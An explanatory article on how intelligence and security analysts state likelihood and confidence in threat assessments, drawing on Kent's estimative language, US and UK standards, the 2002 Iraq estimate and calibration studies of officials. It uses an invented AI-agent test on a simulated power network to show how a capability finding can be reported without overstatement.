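# How uncertain threats from autonomous software are reported to military and security officials

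## How threat assessments state likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies, test laboratories and technology companies warn defence and security officials about possible threats. Since 2020, some of those warnings have concerned autonomous software, meaning programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. The term covers both software that controls a weapon and AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps. Warnings about such software tend to arrive early, when the only evidence is a single laboratory test or one company's published account, and nobody else has checked it. Officials may act too late if they wait for proof, but if they act on every report they will bear the consequences of false positives, which are false claims accepted as true.

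The way people who write and deliver a warning describe their doubt therefore matters a great deal. American analysts were already arguing about how to do this in the early 1950s, and the United States and Britain now have written standards for it. Both countries separate likelihood, which is how probable it is that a statement is true or that an event will happen, from confidence, which is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. The failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons did much to shape the American standard. One of the disputed claims in that estimate concerned unmanned aircraft.

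### From a test to a decision

Take an invented case. A government test centre builds a simulated copy of an electricity company's network and instructs an AI agent to break in and open a circuit breaker. The agent gets twenty attempts and succeeds in four. The engineers write this up in a test report, along with the conditions: nobody was defending the network, its software had well-known flaws, and the agent started with a working password for one office computer. (Had a real company suffered a break-in, the chain would start from an incident report, with logs in place of test runs.)

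An intelligence analyst reads the report alongside other available information and writes an assessment. The assessment opens with its main conclusions, called key judgements, because many readers read no further. A briefing officer then has perhaps ten minutes to present it to a minister, who decides whether to order inspections of the real grid, restrict the agent, ask for more tests or take no action.

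People shorten the account each time they pass it on, and the conditions are the easiest part to cut. "Four of twenty attempts on an undefended simulation" becomes "agents can break into grid networks" and then, when the minister repeats it to a colleague, "AI can black out the country", without anyone having lied. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a drastic remedy from his years on the board that oversaw America's national intelligence estimates. His office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign state might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The staff printed a warning in red across the tables in case they were separated from the cautions in the text.

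Spoken briefings also make it hard to tell evidence from guesses. Kent's essay opens with a briefing officer who points at a map and makes three statements: there is a new airfield here, with a 10,000-foot runway; it is almost certainly a military airfield; and the country could easily lengthen the runway, and sooner or later probably will. Reconnaissance photographs confirm that the airfield exists. Its military purpose is a good inference, and the longer runway is a guess about a decision that the other government may not have made yet. The listener hears all three statements in the same tone of voice, in under a minute, with only "almost certainly" and "probably" to distinguish them.

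Claims about autonomous software come in four kinds, which need different evidence. A *capability* claim is that a system can do something in a test, such as that an agent opened a circuit breaker in four of twenty attempts. A *propensity* claim is that it tends to do something, such as that the agent looked for the breaker in two of a hundred runs of an ordinary maintenance job. An *incident* claim is that it has done something outside testing, such as that an agent cut the power to a town one night in March. A *forecast* claim is that it will do something. A real example is the 2025 judgment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks was "unlikely to 2027".

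Another laboratory can check a claim about an agent's capability by repeating the test. Checking a claim about its propensity to attack without being told to takes many runs under ordinary conditions. To check a claim about an incident, investigators need logs and usually an attribution, a judgement about who or what carried out the attack. Nobody can check a forecast before its date, so until then the reader can judge it only by its wording and the reasons given.

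Ordinary English often blurs statements about capability with statements about likelihood, especially with the word "could". Kent notes in a footnote that analysts used it both for "possible" and for capability alone, as when they wrote that the Soviets could develop a certain radar "though we have no evidence that they are doing so". "An agent could black out the grid" is ambiguous in the same way, because one reader will take it for a test result and another for a prediction.

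### Words for likelihood

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies finished an estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They wrote that readers should consider an attack that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

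Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to attach numbers to words. Their first table had eleven phrases and drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second had five: "almost certain" for about 93 per cent, give or take six points; "probable" for 75, give or take twelve; "chances about even" for 50; "probably not" for 30; and "almost certainly not" for 7. They kept "possible" for important matters to which nobody could attach odds, and they banned adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted, and one retorted that he was giving language a bogus precision. The table never became a standard glossary in the estimates, though one was clearly needed. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the survey that followed Kent's essay, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about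 other expressions.

Kent's idea developed into what analysts now call estimative language, standard words that stand for fixed ranges of probability. In the United States, the rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), titled *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, issued the present directive in January 2015 and has amended it since. It applies to every analytic product of those agencies, including public ones such as the Annual Threat Assessment of 2026. The directive defines seven bands of probability and two sets of words for them, and ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the sets. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British counterpart, the Probability Yardstick, which also has seven bands.

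| US term (alternative) | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (remote) | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely (highly improbable) | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely (improbable) | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance (roughly even odds) | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely (probable) | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
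| Very likely (highly probable) | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain (nearly certain) | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The two scales look similar but can assign different terms to the same probability. An event with a probability of 42 per cent is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Kent would have rejected the British term because it puts an adjective on "possibility", though the scale does define it numerically. The American bands share their edges, while the British bands have gaps between them, so the British scale has no term for a probability of 52 per cent.

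On the yardstick, NCSC's "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three that somebody will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027, but few ministers would understand it that way. Kent worried about this case. He wrote that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" makes it sound like a reassurance.

Assessments could also state likelihood as a number. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, argue that analysts need a probability in mind anyway to pick the right word. They reviewed 379 declassified American estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that only 16 put any figure on a probability, even counting phrases like "close to even". In 70 estimates, the agencies described several possible outcomes without indicating, in words or figures, how probable each was. The UK government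 objects that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 per cent would look more exact than it is. Printing a probability range next to the word answers most of both complaints and adds only a few characters.

### What a confidence level adds

An analyst's confidence in an estimate is separate from the probability it gives. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, an analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a one in two chance of landing heads. Suppose the same analyst, based on two rumours, estimates that a certain general also has a one in two chance of succeeding a certain dictator. Confidence in this second estimate is low because the next good report might change it to 20 or 80 per cent, whereas inspecting the coin will not change the first estimate much.

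The level of confidence in an estimate affects what an official should do. If the likelihood is 50 per cent and confidence is high, waiting for more evidence gains little, and the official may as well decide based on the current estimate. If confidence is low, another test or source may be worth waiting for, provided the delay does little harm. Readers who see only "50 per cent" cannot tell how much confidence lies behind it. They may assume too much certainty, given that security officials have proved overconfident when researchers tested them.

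British analysts state confidence through Analytical Confidence Ratings of high, moderate or low. They base the rating on the information base (the sources), analytical rigour (how well they have examined the information), and the complexity and volatility of the subject, including how fast the situation is changing. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. The UK government has published these criteria, but not how fully an assessment must meet each one to be rated high. For AI agents, the last criterion alone should often lower the rating, because a test of one model may be out of date when its successor appears a few months later.

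ODNI's directive ICD 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence. It lets analysts base their confidence on logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on their understanding of the topic. The first version, from 2007, did not define the levels either. A National Intelligence University paper from about 2019, which ODNI released in 2024, describes the consequences. Most agencies adopted the same three levels but used different criteria for assigning them. All of them put the quality of sources first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Senior readers complained that they could not follow sentences that combined a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts who wrote for the president's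 daily brief to put the two in separate statements.

His instruction became a general rule in 2015, when ODNI ordered that a product using confidence levels "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. The university's paper illustrates the permitted form with an imaginary war. The analyst writes "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and starts the next sentence with "We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because". An analyst may not write "We have moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade".

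The rule did not end the confusion. Agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence at the end of 2018, and analysts seemed to put "moderate" on most products by default. The paper asks whether to keep confidence levels at all, because the evidence that makes an invasion look probable also makes the analyst confident. It describes the two measures as "separate but not separable", and calls it nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade.

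They are right about that sentence, because thin evidence cannot justify a probability of 95 per cent. But most disputed claims about new technology belong in the middle of the scale, where the coin and the general still differ. The better-founded complaint is that a rule about sentences leaves "moderate" as vague as before. Even a definition may not help if the writers ignore it. The American estimate of Iran's nuclear programme in 2007 opened with clear definitions of all three confidence levels, but Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places in its key judgements where the agencies used "confidence" to express probability. They found no judgement with both a likelihood and a confidence level. The agencies wrote "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007, and Friedman and Zeckhauser could not tell from the text whether the agencies put the chance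 of a restart at 20 per cent or 60.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

Congress asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, while the government was making its case against Iraq. These estimates are supposed to be the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessments. The agencies wrote this one in about three weeks, and it wrongly concluded that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

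The classified text contained plenty of doubt. In the National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies admitted near the top, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing an integrated effort to get nuclear weapons. In an annex, it called the reports of Iraqi uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious". Most agencies saw Iraq's orders of aluminium tubes as evidence that it planned to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.

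Another dissent concerned the purpose of an unmanned aircraft. The agencies judged that Iraq was developing one "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent". The US Air Force's director of intelligence accepted that the new aircraft could deliver such agents, calling this "an inherent capability", but said its small size strongly suggested that it was meant for reconnaissance. The Air Force had some standing on the subject because, as CBS News noted, it controlled most of the American military's unmanned aircraft.

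The key judgements ended with a list of confidence levels, which the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints in full. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use them, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share them with al-Qaeda. They had "moderate" confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009, so one label covered two judgements and a likelihood. Nobody had defined the labels, and readers had to reach the end of the key judgements to see them. Friedman and Zeckhauser count 42 paragraphs supporting the main conclusion before INR's two-paragraph dissent.

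CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), came out the same month as the classified text and used many of the same sentences, but it generally expressed less doubt. "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes became "Iraq has continued". Where the agencies had judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, the CIA now wrote that Baghdad "hides large portions" of them. The key judgements no longer acknowledged that information was missing. A later passage did, but it attributed the gap to Iraqi concealment, so the lack of evidence now counted against Iraq. The CIA left out INR's dissent and the list of confidence levels, and replaced the Air Force's named objection with a statement that "most analysts" believed the aircraft was probably for biological weapons. The public paper was more cautious in at least one place, adding "probably"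 before the four chemical agents that the classified text said Iraq had begun to make again. But citizens, and legislators who read only the public paper, had no way of knowing that a whole department disagreed about the nuclear programme. The White House released the key judgements and parts of the dissents on 18 July 2003, four months after the invasion, according to the National Security Archive (2006).

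The Senate Intelligence Committee published its inquiry into pre-war intelligence on Iraq in July 2004, after its staff had reviewed more than 45,000 documents and interviewed over 200 people. Its press release, in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), lists conclusions that every member supported. The committee found that most of the agencies' key judgements either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them, and that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties to policymakers. It also found that analysts and managers had presumed from the start that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

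The committee also described a "layering effect", in which analysts built one assessment on another without carrying forward the earlier uncertainty. If a conclusion depends on three steps, each 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all three hold is about 51 per cent, but an analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 80 per cent.

Paul Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee thought analysts could reasonably have inferred that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but did not know enough to write that Iraq "has" them. In a passage quoted by OnTheIssues, the committee found that the Air Force's footnote had described the unmanned aircraft more accurately. It also found, according to Kerr, that most analysts had believed the aircraft were for conventional missions, whereas the CIA had told the public that "most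 analysts" believed the reverse. CBS News reported that the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency still stood by their claims after the invasion. Feickert's *Iraq* (2004), a briefing for Congress, noted that inspections after the war had found differences between the agencies' description and some aspects of the missile and unmanned aircraft programmes.

It is less clear who was to blame for the rest. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration, but three Democratic senators wrote that officials had pressed the analysts. John McLaughlin, then acting head of the CIA, conceded that the key judgements were not adequately qualified, but added that anyone who read the whole estimate would find "ample material for serious debate". That is a poor defence, because the first pages are written for people who will not read the rest. The committee later compared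 the government's public statements with the intelligence. Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that some of the inaccurate statements had no basis in the agencies' judgements. This was threat inflation, the presentation of a threat as more certain or more serious than the evidence supports, and directives for analysts cannot prevent it in the government's public statements.

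In the intelligence reform act of 2004, Congress ordered regular checks on whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first ICD 203 followed in 2007, and parts of the current text seem to correspond to the estimate's faults. ODNI now requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption, and point out significant disagreements between agencies. They must also assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change a judgement.

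### A headline claim, rewritten

Suppose that the test in the simulated electricity network leaks, and a newspaper prints "AI agent can black out the power grid". An analyst who followed ICD 203 might send the minister this instead:

> A government test centre reports that an AI agent it had instructed to open a circuit breaker in a simulated electricity network did so in four of twenty attempts. Nobody was defending the network, its software had well-known flaws, and the agent began with a working password. No other laboratory has repeated the test. The agent is unlikely (20–45%) to succeed even once in twenty attempts against a working company whose staff watch for intruders. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on a single test and on our assumption that the staff would notice the agent in time. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has tested the agent against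 defenders. The password may also explain most of the four successes. We would raise the likelihood if the agent succeeded in a defended network or without the password, and lower it if a second laboratory could not reproduce the result. We know of no real incident of this kind, and the test was not designed to find out whether the agent would attempt a break-in unasked.

The headline turned a claim about capability into a forecast, and one simulated company into a national grid. The rewritten version reports the test as a test. Its judgement covers only what this agent can do now, which someone could check, and not what next year's agents might do. It gives percentages beside "unlikely" because a British reader would otherwise take the word to mean 25 to 35 per cent. One test does not give the analyst grounds for "very unlikely", a band much nearer the end of the scale, although that phrase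 would have sounded calmer.

The full assessment runs to about 180 words, but a briefing officer may have time for only forty. A shorter version could read, "In one test on a simulated network with no defenders, an agent told to open a circuit breaker succeeded in four of twenty attempts. We doubt it would succeed on a real company's network, but the evidence is limited."

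## How accurately military and security officials judge uncertainty

When an analyst writes "unlikely (20–45%)", the probability may be wrong, and the minister who reads it may misunderstand it. The two largest bodies of evidence on how well people in defence and security judge probabilities conflict. Officials who answered a survey were far too sure of themselves, whereas Canadian intelligence analysts who wrote real assessments were too cautious. The findings on how readers interpret a stated probability are more consistent and mostly discouraging.

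### Calibration and the Brier score

A single judgement is little evidence of how well someone judges uncertainty. If a general gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of success and it fails, the general may have judged badly or had bad luck. Researchers therefore collect many judgements and measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. When a well-calibrated official rates statements at 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them are true. Overconfident officials give probabilities too close to 0 or 100 per cent, so fewer than 90 per cent of the statements they rate at 90 per cent are true, and more than 10 per cent of those they rate at 10 per cent are true.

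An official can be perfectly calibrated and still give useless estimates. If half the statements in a survey are true, an official who answers "50 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. A good judge also gives higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, a skill psychologists call discrimination.

The Brier score takes account of both. The penalty for each answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An official who gives 0.75 to a true statement gets a penalty of (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625. The score is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

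Suppose an official gives each of 100 statements a 90 per cent chance, and 58 of them are true. The true ones cost 0.01 each and the false ones 0.81 each, an average of about 0.35. Had the official said 58 per cent each time, the average would have been about 0.24. In general, if an official gives the probability *p* to a group of statements and a share *f* of them is true, the average penalty is

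*f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)²

In the example, *f*(1 − *f*) is 0.244. That part comes from the official not knowing which statements are true, and only more knowledge would reduce it. The remaining 0.102 is the square of the gap between 0.90 and 0.58. The official could have avoided it by expressing more doubt, without learning more about the subject.

### The survey of 1,894 officials

The 58 per cent figure is a real result, reported by Jeffrey Friedman in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Between 2015 and 2023, he collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 students at four institutions that train officers and civilian officials: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three-quarters of the students were serving military personnel, and the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence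 agencies and similar bodies. In most classes more than 90 per cent of students took part, so the results do not come only from people who were keen to volunteer.

Each participant estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

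When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. (The figure is 57 per cent in Friedman's detailed results, which cover only answers given as numbers.) Statements they gave an 80 per cent chance were true 55 per cent of the time, and those they gave 95 per cent were true 62 per cent of the time. When they said they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

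The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of the participants did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to everything. Sixteen per cent could have expected to do better by picking probabilities at random. The statements to which participants gave higher probabilities were more often true, so they did know something, but their excessive certainty worsened their scores more than that knowledge improved them. Ninety-six per cent would have scored better if they had attached less certainty to every judgement.

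A group of 775 members of the public, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took the same survey as one War College class. They were roughly as overconfident as the officials. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, did much better. Outcomes they gave a 95 per cent chance happened about 85 per cent of the time. This comparison is weaker because they were answering different questions.

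The officials were still overconfident when they answered in words instead of percentages. To test whether unfamiliarity with percentages explained their poor results, Friedman had a random subset in four rounds of the survey use words that the American agencies recommended at the time. Statements these participants called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. The overconfidence looked even worse in forecasts than in judgements about present facts, although he could not make the two sets of questions equally hard.

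The survey answers are first impressions, because nobody in these classes could consult sources, argue with colleagues or send a draft for review. Friedman accepts this limit but argues that first impressions anchor later thinking, and that officials often have no time for anything more. He gives the example of senior members of the Bush administration, who assumed in 2003 that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq. His results probably describe the people who receive a warning better than the people who write it, since a minister with ten minutes for a briefing is in much the same position as a student filling in the survey. It is unknown whether the errors would be the same size for claims about AI agents, because the questions he describes are about troops, oil exports, refugees and elections, on which officials have had years to form a view.

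### The pull towards yes

The officials were more overconfident when they thought a statement was probably true than when they thought it was probably false. Statements they rated at 90 per cent were true 57 per cent of the time, a gap of 33 points, while statements they rated at 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time, a gap of 22. They seemed more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one. But the wording of the questions could have produced this pattern, so Friedman ran an experiment.

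He wrote questions in opposite pairs and gave each participant one version at random. In one pair, half were asked how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half were asked how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two claims can't both be true, so the average answers should add up to 100 per cent, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions the sum averaged 110 per cent, and it was above 100 for 244 of them.

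An excess of ten points across a pair is only five points per question, too little to turn a baseless rumour into a 90 per cent certainty. But the error raises the estimate for whichever statement people are asked about, and a warning is nearly always a positive statement. If half a ministry's staff estimated the chance that an AI agent had broken into a network, and the other half estimated the chance that people had done it unaided, both groups' estimates would probably be too high.

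Friedman's two possible explanations are that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they are inclined to agree with what they are asked. He suggests that the same tendency contributes to threat inflation, though he did not test that. He recommends asking about all the possibilities together. In 2002, for example, American agencies could have divided 100 per cent probability among centrifuges, conventional rockets and other uses for Iraq's aluminium tubes. Asking only whether the tubes were for centrifuges may have made analysts more inclined to say yes, but the tubes turned out to be for rockets.

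### Two minutes of training

In another experiment, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen participants extra material at the start of the survey. It explained that earlier classes had been overconfident, showed this on a graph, and said that almost everyone would have scored better by expressing less certainty. Participants spent an average of two minutes on it. They scored 0.274 (lower is better), compared with 0.291 for the 643 who had not seen it. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

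This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who answers "50 per cent" every time. The training closed about two-fifths of the gap. Friedman calculates that 91 per cent of the improvement came from greater caution, as the average answer moved from 28 percentage points away from 50 per cent to 23. The training therefore did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones. He surveyed each person only once, immediately after the training, so he could not tell whether the effect would last even a day. He also cites two longer courses that improved accuracy, a one-hour online course for volunteer forecasters and a set of six videos for intelligence analysts.

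### The Canadian analysts

Training people to be less certain helps only if they are too certain already. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian strategic assessment unit made in its ordinary work over about six years. The forecasts showed high discrimination and good calibration. Where the analysts erred, they were underconfident, so events they rated as likely happened more often than their stated probabilities.

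*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* later extended the pair's work to 3,622 forecasts extracted from intelligence reports. They could convert the wording of 2,013 of these into probabilities. The analysts were again very well calibrated, with some underconfidence. The pair found no support for the objection that the analysts had mainly been forecasting easy things.

An account of the earlier study in the magazine Policy Options adds that senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and that harder forecasts were more underconfident than easier ones. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The researchers attribute the reversal to accountability, because analysts fear being wrong about the hardest and most important calls. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019), a commentary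 on another accuracy study, gives the same explanation for why forecasts that mattered more to policy were more underconfident. The explanation is plausible, but the forecasts show only that caution and importance were correlated.

The two findings can both be true because the tasks were different. The Canadians were specialists writing about their own region for readers who might hold them accountable for their judgements, while the officials were answering unfamiliar questions quickly. Friedman suspects that an organisation's procedures may reduce its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. Procedures do not always have that effect, and he cites a study of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation that were quite overconfident at first but improved over time, and another of 99 American forecasts that were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

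The disagreement affects how officials should use an assessment. Friedman advises them to treat a "likely" outcome as closer to 60 per cent than to 90, and to apply the same correction to advice from others. This is sensible for their own hunches, but applying it to a finished assessment may count the same doubt twice. If a cautious unit writes 75 per cent for events that happen 85 per cent of the time, a minister who lowers the figure to 60 moves it further from the truth. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* similarly warns that managers who train every analyst to beware of overconfidence, without first finding out which way each one errs, may only produce underconfidence and assessments too vague to use.

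An agency can find out which error it makes only by scoring its judgments for accuracy. According to Friedman, American agencies have traditionally resisted this, arguing that the results would expose analysts to excessive criticism. Scoring need not take long, since Friedman ran his survey and gave a class its individual results in about twenty minutes.

Britain's NCSC forecast that fully automated advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely to 2027". If "unlikely" means 30 per cent, the squared-error penalty is 0.49 if somebody develops such attacks by then and 0.09 if nobody does. Neither score would be enough to judge whether 30 per cent was a good estimate, but officials could begin to judge such estimates from the scores of a hundred similar forecasts.

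### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

Readers can misunderstand even a well-judged probability. In 1961 America's Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 per cent chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said only that it had "a fair chance". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy understood it as favourable odds. Kennedy later resented that the doubt had not been expressed more clearly.

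By the early 1970s some senior readers of intelligence reports were asking for numerical probabilities. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the pressure to officials such as Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defence, who disliked phrases like "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will". In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, began printing percentages beside judgements in some reports, along with a letter from A (high) to C (low) for the analyst's confidence in the sources. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became director that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

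At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, especially in reports on current events, but few saw any use for the letters. In July 1976 the agency dropped the letters and began to put a percentage on every major judgement in its short notices. It continued to do so until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years.

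The practice then faded, and Marchio has found no document that explains why. He thinks the main reason was that its backers left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had already doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". Analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look precise. One analyst who wrote the notices recalled that some colleagues had too little training and that nobody consistently tracked whether the judgements proved accurate. Few readers outside the Pentagon seem to have missed the numbers. In interviews published in 1977, none of 97 producers and readers of intelligence mentioned the experiments as an example to follow.

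The trial is therefore poor evidence against percentages. The 17 per cent of DIA's readers who answered mostly liked them. DIA did not test whether readers understood percentages better than words, and without a record of outcomes it could not know whether events given a 70 per cent chance happened 70 per cent of the time.

### What senior officers ask for

Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten Norwegian decision-makers, mostly generals and admirals, and separately eight intelligence analysts for *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence* (2019). Most of the senior officers preferred likelihood to be expressed in words. Everyone interviewed found the concept of uncertainty hard to pin down. None could give a concrete example of anyone classifying or weighing the uncertainties in an assessment, or adding them up to see which mattered most.

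The officers complained that they could not see how analysts arrived at a confidence level. Several thought that analysts kept to facts when they should have been making predictions, and one wanted them to dare to be explicit about uncertainties. Military planners usually receive descriptions of an enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Most of the officers wanted several alternatives when time allowed, each with its own likelihood and confidence level. This is similar to Friedman's remedy for false positives, although the officers drew on their experience of command.

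Officers and analysts also agreed that it was important to know whether more intelligence would alter a decision. A commander should be able to learn this from a confidence level but often cannot. The interviews cannot show how common these views are, because they covered only ten decision-makers, all from one country and chosen by the researchers. The interviews also record what officers like, which may differ from what they understand.

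### How readers interpret words and lines

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues describe one study in which members of the public in Britain and Australia read sentences from a United Nations climate report containing phrases such as "very likely". Participants had the official table of meanings in front of them, but only about a quarter of their best estimates fell within the official ranges. Apparently people keep using their own meaning for a familiar word even when given a definition.

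Ho and colleagues then built a scale from how readers understood the phrases. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, could substitute for each of eight phrases. They averaged the answers into a curve for each phrase and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where one became a better description than the other. The new scale matched 79 per cent of the judgements of 27 British analysts. The American scale matched only 53 per cent, and the one Britain's Defence Intelligence then used matched 56 per cent.

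Some of this improvement comes with a loss of precision. The new scale did especially well at the extremes, where the American bands are narrow and the analysts' own meanings were broad. The Canadians, for example, thought on average that "remote chance" best described 23 per cent. A scale that follows that usage increases agreement, but the phrase can then no longer single out a 2 per cent risk of something terrible. The groups were also small, and a scale that suited these Canadian and British analysts may not suit ministers.

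Pictures might avoid the problem of expressing uncertainty in words. For *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets charts linking twelve people to an insurgent group. The links were labelled with words in one chart, varied from white to black in another, and varied in thickness in a third. The participants estimated how likely each person was to belong to the group.

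People disagreed widely about how probable a link in a chart was, whether the chart showed this by words, line darkness or line thickness. The highest and lowest estimates were typically 64 percentage points apart for a word, 56 for a level of darkness and 53 for a thickness, and the differences between these three figures could be due to chance. When a link appeared a second time in the same chart, people repeated their estimate 84 per cent of the time for words but only 54 per cent for thickness. About a fifth did not read darker lines as more probable. The researchers left out a key to see what people would assume, so charts with a key might be read more consistently.

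The words came from the British yardstick, with one American term added. Dutch participants interpreted some of them very differently from the yardstick, which should worry anyone who briefs allies in English. The yardstick defines "remote chance" as no more than about 5 per cent, but the median Dutch estimate was 30 per cent, the same as for "unlikely" and well above the 10 per cent for "highly unlikely". "Realistic possibility" means a little under 50 per cent to a British analyst, but the median Dutch estimate was 60 per cent. Dhami and colleagues had expected the participants to have difficulty because they were not native English speakers, but the study had no English-speaking group for comparison.

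### Numbers or words

*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) notes that after the intelligence failure over Iraq, nearly all the Western intelligence organisations that set rules for expressing probability chose standard words. The best argument for numbers is that readers understand them better. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,202 people were given probabilities as words, numbers or both. On all three of the study's measures, readers came closer to the intended meaning with numbers, with or without words, than with words alone.

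Analysts can also multiply numerical probabilities when a conclusion depends on several steps, which they can't do with words such as "likely". To measure how accurate its judgments are, an agency needs numbers, or at least words that convert into them.

One argument for expressing uncertainty in words is that most people who have to do it find words more natural than numbers, as the Norwegian officers did. DIA dropped its percentages soon after the officials who had demanded them left. Words also avoid the false precision that the UK government objects to. Numbers can be unclear too. Ho and colleagues point out that one reader may take "30 per cent" to mean exactly 30, another about 30 and a third at least 30.

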